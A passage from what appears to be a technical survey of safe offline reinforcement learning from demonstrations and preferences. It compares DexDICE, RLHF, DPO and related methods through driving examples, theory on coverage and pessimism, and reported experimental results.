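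OSIL also depends on what the marked examples have in common. When the examples included low-reward trajectories as well as high-cost ones, neither OSIL nor the baselines learned safe policies on the two tasks tested. An agent can earn little reward by standing still, circling or heading in the wrong direction, so 50 examples may be too few to cover all the behaviour to avoid.

### Two kinds of expert in DexDICE

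SafeMIL and OSIL infer good behaviour from bad examples. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two sets of good examples, safe demonstrations that may be slow and high-reward demonstrations that may be dangerous. It also uses a large unlabelled collection, which shows how the environment responds to actions in many more situations.

TraC has no good label for a fast, risky trip. If the trip counts as desirable, the policy learns the risky steps, and if it counts as undesirable, the policy learns to avoid the fast ones. DexDICE instead learns from the safe demonstrations which steps are acceptable, and from the high-reward demonstrations how often to take them. Write $d^S$ and $d^H$ for the stationary distributions of the two kinds of demonstration. DexDICE solves

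$$\min_d\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^H) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,a) = 0 \text{ wherever } d^S(s,a) = 0,$$

together with the Bellman flow constraint from the SafeDICE derivation.

For a single decision about how to deal with a slow vehicle, the table compares DexDICE's solution with a compromise that minimises the sum of the KL divergences from both drivers.

| Action | Safe driver | Fast driver | Compromise | DexDICE |
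|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind it | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Overtake when the road is clear | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Overtake into oncoming traffic | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Both solutions rule out the dangerous manoeuvre, but the compromise also copies much of the safe driver's waiting. DexDICE keeps the fast driver's preference for overtaking on a clear road because the safe driver sometimes overtakes there too. If the safe driver never overtook, DexDICE would always have to wait, so the method needs some overlap between the two kinds of demonstration.

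DexDICE estimates three density ratios, all relative to the unlabelled distribution $d^U$. One discriminator estimates $d^S/d^U$, and a step counts as safe if this ratio is above a threshold. Seo and colleagues set the threshold so that it rejects less than 1 per cent of the steps in the safe demonstrations. Another discriminator estimates $d^H/d^U$, whose logarithm acts as a reward. The remaining ratio, $w = d/d^U$, gives the weights for cloning the unlabelled data:

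$$w(s,a) = \exp\left(\log\frac{d^H(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)} + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}_S(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\nu(s')\right] - \nu(s) - 1\right).$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_S$ is 1 for steps that count as safe and 0 for others, $\nu$ is the multiplier for the flow constraint, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the safety constraint. With $\lambda = 5$, a safe step has 148 times the weight of an otherwise identical unsafe one. The weight of a risky step in the high-reward demonstrations stays above zero for any finite $\lambda$.

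Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal policy, which takes only steps above the threshold, has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region. The proof assumes that the safe demonstrations contain no unsafe steps and that the discriminator's error is small everywhere. The trained policy gives every action some probability, so it differs from the ideal policy, and Seo and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover it. The safe demonstrations in their DSRL experiments are trajectories with a low total cost, which may still include a few unsafe steps.

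### DexDICE on DSRL and on a robot

For each of the 38 DSRL tasks, Seo and colleagues chose 10 safe and 10 high-reward trajectories by their recorded totals and used the entire dataset as the unlabelled collection. DemoDICE-S minimises a weighted sum of divergences from both kinds of demonstration, much like the compromise above. CDT and TraC used estimated reward and cost labels. Each cell shows normalised reward, then normalised cost.

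| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning high-reward demonstrations | 0.46 / 1.99 | 0.57 / 1.47 | 0.76 / 1.68 | 5 of 38 |
| DemoDICE-S | 0.27 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 1.02 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 32 of 38 |
| CDT, estimated labels | 0.43 / 1.46 | 0.44 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 20 of 38 |
| TraC, estimated labels | 0.19 / 0.86 | 0.35 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 29 of 38 |
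| DexDICE | 0.37 / 0.71 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.69 | 31 of 38 |

DemoDICE-S was safe on one more task than DexDICE, but DexDICE earned more reward in every suite. This is what we would expect from the overtaking example. In separate tests on six tasks, DexDICE performed poorly when it had only two safe demonstrations, and when only 5 per cent of the high-reward demonstrations were also safe.

Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. One person drove it 114 times with a joystick, including 10 deliberately aggressive runs and 10 deliberately cautious ones. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, taking 16.9 seconds on average, and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the cautious runs succeeded eight times, took 36.0 seconds and spent 3.81 per cent of its time too close to obstacles. DemoDICE-U, a variant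 that also uses the unlabelled data, succeeded eight times, took 15.9 seconds and spent 0.69 per cent of its time too close. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent.

### Comparisons with the direct methods

The SafeMIL and OSIL papers include no tests against PreSa, PREFINE or TraC, and the OSIL paper includes none against SafeMIL either. DexDICE's main comparison includes TraC but not PreSa or PREFINE.

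The TraC result is weak evidence about direct learning from human judgements. To supply the totals TraC needs, Seo and colleagues trained two discriminators on the demonstrations and turned their outputs into a yes-or-no reward and cost for every step. With these estimated labels, TraC's rewards were roughly half as high as with recorded totals. Different cost limits may explain part of the drop, but errors in the labels are a likely cause. The test shows that TraC is a poor choice when somebody has only 20 demonstrations and must estimate everything else, but not how it would do if people sorted more of the trajectories.

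A direct loss could use unlabelled data by treating all of it as preferred. DExperts did roughly this in the SafeDICE experiments, and its costs were about the same as those of plain cloning. Estimating which unlabelled behaviour is good therefore seems worthwhile when labels are scarce, although the SafeMIL and OSIL experiments show that the result depends heavily on the estimation method.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) compares versions of one method with and without a reward model. The preferences come from simulated users who want different things but all avoid the same dangers. The method learns a range of skills from these preferences, and another policy then chooses among them to maximise a new task's reward, which does not account for safety. Safe-VPL learns the skills through a reward model and offline reinforcement learning, while Safe-CPL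 trains them directly with CPL's loss.

Across six simulated tasks, Safe-VPL had an average normalized reward of 0.93 and cost of 0.03, and Safe-CPL had 0.92 and 0.02. A reward of 1 matches a method with access to the true safety signal, and a cost of 1 matches a policy trained on the task reward alone. Safe-VPL earned more reward on the ant task (0.90 against 0.76), and Safe-CPL earned more on the swimming task (0.99 against 0.88). Each version learned from artificial preferences that matched its own assumption about what preferences depend on, which is summed reward for Safe-VPL and regret for Safe-CPL.

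Lin and Brown's results also show that combining sources doesn't always require a reward model for the preferences. When they fitted one reward model to all the users' preferences and added it to the new task's reward with equal weight, the average reward was 0.82 and the cost 0.05. The result depended strongly on the weight and worsened when one group of users supplied most of the preferences. Choosing among skills avoided most of this problem, with or without a reward model. In Safe-CPL, the policy that chooses the skills must still estimate a value function for the new task.

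## What two-stage and direct methods can recover from the same data

Lin and Brown's versions with and without a reward model performed about equally well. Theory predicts this in an ideal case, but one route can outperform the other when a condition of that case fails. Almost all of this theory compares RLHF, as the two-stage route, with DPO or a closely related method, and does not include a cost limit.

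### When both routes reach the same policy

A reward model cannot contain more information about people's judgements than the comparisons used to train it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from this fact in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solution under three conditions. The reward model and the policy's log-probabilities must be able to express exactly the same reward functions. Both methods must find the exact optimum of their losses. If there is a reference policy, the policy network must also be able to represent the best policy under DPO's loss. The result then holds for any number of comparisons, however little of the possible behaviour they cover.

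In the two-answer example from the section on DPO, 73 per cent of people prefer the first answer. RLHF first fits a reward difference of 1 to this preference, then trains a policy that chooses the first answer 73 per cent of the time, while DPO fits the policy to the 73 per cent directly.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with unlimited comparisons, two-stage and direct methods both find the best policy if the reward model can represent people's true reward and the policy network can represent that policy.

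### When one of the networks is too simple

Suppose that when a car comes up behind a slow vehicle, the road ahead is clear half the time and has oncoming traffic the other half. Overtaking is worth 1 more than waiting when the road is clear and 9 less when there is traffic. The reference policy overtakes half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The reward model can distinguish the two situations, but the policy network cannot, so it has to overtake equally often in both.

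RLHF learns both reward differences and averages them, which gives $(1-9)/2 = -4$. The best available policy overtakes with odds of $e^{-4}$, or 1.8 per cent of the time. DPO instead fits the preferences. On the clear road 73 per cent of people prefer overtaking, and in traffic almost nobody does, so DPO's policy overtakes 37 per cent of the time. DPO does worse because once nearly everyone rejects an action, any further danger hardly changes the preferences.

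Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF always does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better, when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network is too limited to represent the optimal policy. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers does not always close the gap. But the proof assumes unlimited data. With a reward difference of 9, only about one person in 8,100 would prefer overtaking in traffic. A real dataset would probably contain no such judgement, so the reward model could not learn the size of the difference.

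DPO does better if the reward model is the limited network. If the policy can distinguish the two situations but the reward model cannot, the reward model learns one score difference for both, and the RLHF policy overtakes 37 per cent of the time in both. The DPO policy overtakes 73 per cent of the time on the clear road and about 0.01 per cent in traffic. Small reward models are common, and Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

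More data would not correct this error. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, show that if the best reward model is off by at most $\epsilon$ on every answer, their bound for RLHF includes an extra loss of up to $2\epsilon$, however many comparisons there are. With DPO, one can avoid this loss by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows.

If both networks are too simple but can express the same reward functions, the two-stage and direct methods again reach the same policy. If one network can express more reward functions than the other, either method may produce the better policy, even the one with the less expressive network.

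Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using prompts from a safety dataset. They used a separate model of harmlessness as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. As predicted, RLHF did better with the limited policy and DPO did better with the limited reward model. However, the "strong" reward model was the true reward, so the tests do not show whether RLHF could have learned it from comparisons. They also used an online version of DPO, which generated new answers during training.

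### When comparisons are few

A simple function usually takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated one, and reward functions are often simpler than good policies. In Swamy and colleagues' maze example, learning the reward only requires data showing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, while learning the policy directly requires data that rank the directions in every cell.

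Nika and colleagues calculate how much this matters when a reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and a policy's log-probabilities depend on $d_P$ features. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants, coverage factors and the effect of the penalty, the loss of reward grows as

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

DPO's best temperature is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, where $d_P$ is the number of policy features and $n$ is the number of comparisons. At that temperature, DPO's term is also $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. With 10 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 10,000 comparisons, the term is 0.03 for RLHF and 0.32 for DPO. DPO would need 100 times as many comparisons to match RLHF.

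Nika and colleagues also conclude that with equal numbers of features, RLHF does better on small datasets and DPO on large ones. This probably reflects how they derived their bounds. Shi and colleagues point out that in the simple linear case, the reward model and the policy have the same optimal parameters and need the same number of samples. If both methods return the same policy, neither is better, even if their bounds differ.

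Shi and colleagues study two-token answers to find a real difference between models of equal size. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can use this sparsity, but the policy's choice of first token also depends on what the second is likely to be, which mixes the reward with the reference policy and destroys the sparsity. The squared error in reward differences is then at most of order $k \log d / n$ for a suitable reward model and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, these rates differ by a factor of about 14.

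The proof covers a narrower case than this comparison suggests. It fixes the second token's parameters at their true values, and the lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, or a million comparisons in the example. The reward model must also use an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is usually too slow in practice. Shi and colleagues give a weaker bound of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ for a fast estimator, but this is larger than $d/n$ when $n$ exceeds $d^2$, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the fast version.

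Their experiment gives more practical support. They trained reward models and DPO policies from the same language model, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from the safety dataset. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate reward model did better than the reward implied by DPO's policy on both general quality and safety.

For control tasks there is only theory. Nika and colleagues extend their bounds to decision problems where each action has a single possible outcome, and expect RLHF to do better there because even a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Their version of DPO scores a trajectory by

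$$\beta \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t,a_t)},$$

which brings back a ratio of stationary distributions. It appears because their penalty measures the distance between stationary distributions. With a penalty on action probabilities, policy ratios are enough for complete trips from the same starting state, as in the derivation of CPL.

### Experiments on summarising text

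Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes more closely by training Pythia language models to summarise online posts, using the same human comparisons, starting model and optimiser for both. In the direct version, they ran DPO on the human comparisons. In the two-stage version, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries.

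With GPT-4o judging the summaries, the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether the models learned from all the comparisons or only a fraction. A reward model also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons. This involved no new human judgements, so DPO had evidently not extracted everything useful from the existing ones.

The reward model also predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than a policy's log-probabilities did, and DPO's log policy ratios were the least accurate. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries.

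Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is easier than writing one. Training a neural network tends to find simple functions first, so the reward model learns a simple rule, and the second stage considers only policies that are best for such a rule. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, which supports their suggestion. Nearly tripling the number of posts for the second stage hardly improved the results, which counts against the alternative explanation that the extra summaries merely make training easier.

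They then removed the difference in difficulty in two ways. With summaries of only two words, the two-stage version gained at most about 1 percentage point. It gained nothing when the reward counted the words that matched a human-written summary in the same order, because judging an answer then requires knowing the best one. These results fit the explanation well, but they all come from summarisation.

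Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to be larger on tasks that need longer planning. If they are right, control tasks should favour a reward model, but the comparisons in earlier sections are mixed. CPL beat its two-stage baseline on five of six robot-arm tasks, and PreSa was safe on more tasks than the offline version of Safe RLHF. Unlike the summarisation models, the control methods could not safely generate new behaviour during training. A more accurate reward model helps an offline agent only if the second stage can find a good policy from recordings.

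### Thin coverage and pessimism

The two routes remain equivalent even when coverage is thin, but only because both can then be wrong in the same way. In the three-action example from the section on CPL, DPO's loss does not limit how often the policy takes the unjudged action. RLHF computes its penalty over all three actions, so it would return to the reference policy if the reward model gave them equal scores. But the comparisons do not determine the unjudged action's score. If the reward model happened to score that action 5 higher than the others, the policy would take it 94 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$, despite the penalty.

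Pessimism addresses this problem by lowering estimates where the data are sparse. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an online agent should instead overestimate uncertain actions, because trying them provides information, but an offline agent can't try them. Suppose many comparisons put one route's value at 1.0, give or take 0.1, and a few put another's at 1.5, give or take 1.0. A pessimistic algorithm compares the low ends of these ranges, 0.9 and 0.5, and chooses the first route.

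Pessimism also reduces how much the data must cover. Without it, the data must cover every policy the algorithm might choose, because overestimating the value of a single policy can lead the algorithm to choose it. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover others poorly.

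Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a guarantee for a two-stage method. It first finds all the reward functions that explain the comparisons nearly as well as the best one does. It then chooses the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left( \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[r(\tau)] \right),$$

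where $\mathcal{R}$ is this set of reward functions and $\mu$ is a fixed distribution of trajectories, such as the recorded one. Subtracting the second average is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If $\mu$ is the recorded distribution, the new policy should do at least as well as the recorded behaviour.

With $N$ comparisons, the policy's loss compared with a chosen target policy shrinks in proportion to $C\kappa/\sqrt{N}$, apart from a factor for the complexity of the reward functions. The coefficient $C$ measures how much larger the reward errors can be on the target policy's trajectories than on the recorded pairs. If $C$ is 10 instead of 1, the method needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The factor $\kappa$ grows with the possible size of reward differences, because preferences change little when one option is already far better.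 The proof assumes that the candidate rewards include the true one. The minimisation inside the maximisation is hard to compute, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint on $r$ with a penalty.

Learning from comparisons of whole trajectories requires better coverage than learning from recorded rewards. Suppose a target policy makes 20 particular turns, and the recorded drivers make each of them half the time, independently. Every turn is common in the data, but only about one trip in a million includes all 20. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of single steps is not always enough to learn from whole-trajectory comparisons, however many there are, even if the reward is a sum over steps. Their result also applies to direct methods, because the proof covers any way of turning the data into a policy. Extra assumptions about the reward can help, for example that the same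 few features determine it everywhere.

For language models, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) concludes that the coverage coefficient is probably enormous in realistic settings, and proposes collecting new judgements during training. Ordinary RLHF penalises distance from the reference policy whether or not the reward there is uncertain, so it is not pessimistic in Zhan and colleagues' sense.

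A cruder form of caution keeps the second stage away from actions that the recorded agents would not have taken. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* to address the objection that policies exploit errors in reward models. Their method, PRC, first trains a reward model and clones the recorded behaviour. The second stage may then choose only actions within a fixed distance $r$ of the cloned action, as described in the 2024 preprint, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*. If the clone would steer 0.3 and $r$ is 0.1, the policy can steer only between 0.2 and 0.4, even if the reward model gives a sharper turn a much higher score.

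Xu and colleagues report that, on simulated robot tasks with artificial preferences, PRC always found better policies than those that produced the data. This partly answers the objection. However, the limit applies to each action, so a car that steers 0.1 too far to the right at every step can still reach places that no recording shows. The second stage also learns by acting in the environment, using the learned reward instead of the true one, so it would not be safe to run on a real road.

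### Joining parts of two trajectories

Thin coverage matters most when no single recording contains all of the best behaviour. Suppose the data has two trips, A and B, that start from the same place, and the cost limit is 5. Driver A waits behind a slow vehicle, while driver B overtakes into oncoming traffic. Both reach the same junction in the same state, then A takes a slow road and B takes a fast one.

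| Trip | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B | 2 + 8 = 10 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| A's start, then B's end | 2 + 8 = 10 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B's start, then A's end | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

The best plan is to wait like A and then take the fast road like B. This plan earns the highest reward at a cost of only 1. A two-stage method can find it if it has accurate rewards and costs for each half. Reinforcement learning can join the halves because the value of the fast road does not depend on how the car reached the junction.

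TraC sorts trajectories by their totals, so it would mark B as undesirable and lower the probability of all its actions, including the choice of the fast road. Suppose the reference policy chooses each option half the time, A counts as desirable, both trips have equal weight in the loss, the temperature is 1 and there is no discount. The reference policy then has a total loss of 1.39. A policy that follows A nine times in ten at both decisions has a loss of 0.31, with an expected reward of 3.7 and a cost of 1.9. A policy that waits nine times in ten and then takes the fast road nine times in ten is better, with the same cost and a reward of 9.3, but its loss is 1.64, so training moves away from it.

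But a two-stage method does not solve this problem automatically. If people judge only whole trips, their judgements fit costs of 9 and 1 for B's halves as well as 1 and 9. Under the second assignment, the joined trip has a cost of 9 and breaks the limit. A pessimistic method would have to allow for this and choose A, as TraC does. The two-stage method needs other recordings or judgements that show which half of B was dangerous.

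Judging the halves separately would help both two-stage and direct methods. With a limit of 2.5 for each half, only B's start is unsafe, and people would prefer B's end to A's. A direct method such as PreSa could then learn to wait first and take the fast road afterwards. These labels can still miss consequences that come after a segment ends.

Labels based on regret avoid this if people judge short segments and know the best safe way to continue from each state. Suppose they count each unit of cost as a loss of 1. A's start then has a regret of 0 and B's start 9, while A's end has a regret of 7 and B's end 0, so CPL's loss would favour A's start and B's end. But if people judge whole trips, the regrets are 7 for A and 9 for B, so 88 per cent of them prefer A and the loss again lowers the probability of B's good ending. If people judged only task performance, they would prefer B, and CPL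 would reinforce the dangerous overtaking.

Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for the shortest possible segments, where people compare two actions in the same state by their optimal advantage. The data must cover the best policy's states and actions and the alternatives in each state, but not whole trajectories. Near-ties between the best action and others must also not be too common. These labels make stitching easier because the labeller has already worked out what each action leads to, which is hard to do after watching a few seconds of driving.

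### Inspecting and reusing a learned cost

A separate cost model lets developers look for such mistakes before training a policy. If the model gave B's start a cost of 1 and its end a cost of 9, someone who watched the recording would see that the costs were reversed. With a direct policy, developers can see only that it rarely takes the fast road, which could mean that the road is slow, that it is dangerous, or that it appeared in a bad trip.

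Developers can also check a cost model against held-out safety labels, as Dai and colleagues did for Safe RLHF. Direct methods allow a similar check because the log policy ratios give a score for any recorded segment. However, these scores were less accurate than a reward model's in the summarisation experiments. The scores are not in units of cost, so a developer cannot add them up to check whether the policy meets a limit. For either method, a test on recorded behaviour can miss errors in situations that only the new policy reaches.

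Xu and colleagues describe a learned reward model as a transferable definition of the task. A learned cost model can also be transferred. For example, a company could combine one model of dangerous driving with different rewards for taxis and delivery vans, without asking people to judge danger again. This works only if the original judgements covered the situations both vehicles drive in.

A developer with a cost model can also change the limit. If the limit in the example rose from 5 to 10, only the second stage would have to run again, because the model's costs would stay the same. TraC would have to sort the trips again, since B would now be safe, and train a new policy. PreSa would need new safety labels and a new policy, because its labels record only whether each segment met the old limit.

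In practice, the advantage is smaller if the cost model also learned from yes-or-no labels. These labels show whether a trajectory is over or under the old limit but not by how much, a weakness that PbCRL tries to correct. Moving the limit on the model's learned scale makes the policy stricter or looser, but by an unknown number of unsafe events. Reusing the model under a new limit therefore requires some recorded costs, or labels at several limits, to relate its outputs to actual costs.

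Reusing the learned scores saves human judgements more than computing time. Safe RLHF must repeat its slow second stage for each new limit, and this can take longer than training a whole policy with SafeDPO. Methods that apply the learned scores during deployment, such as Kazantzidis and colleagues' planner, can change the trade-off without training a new policy.
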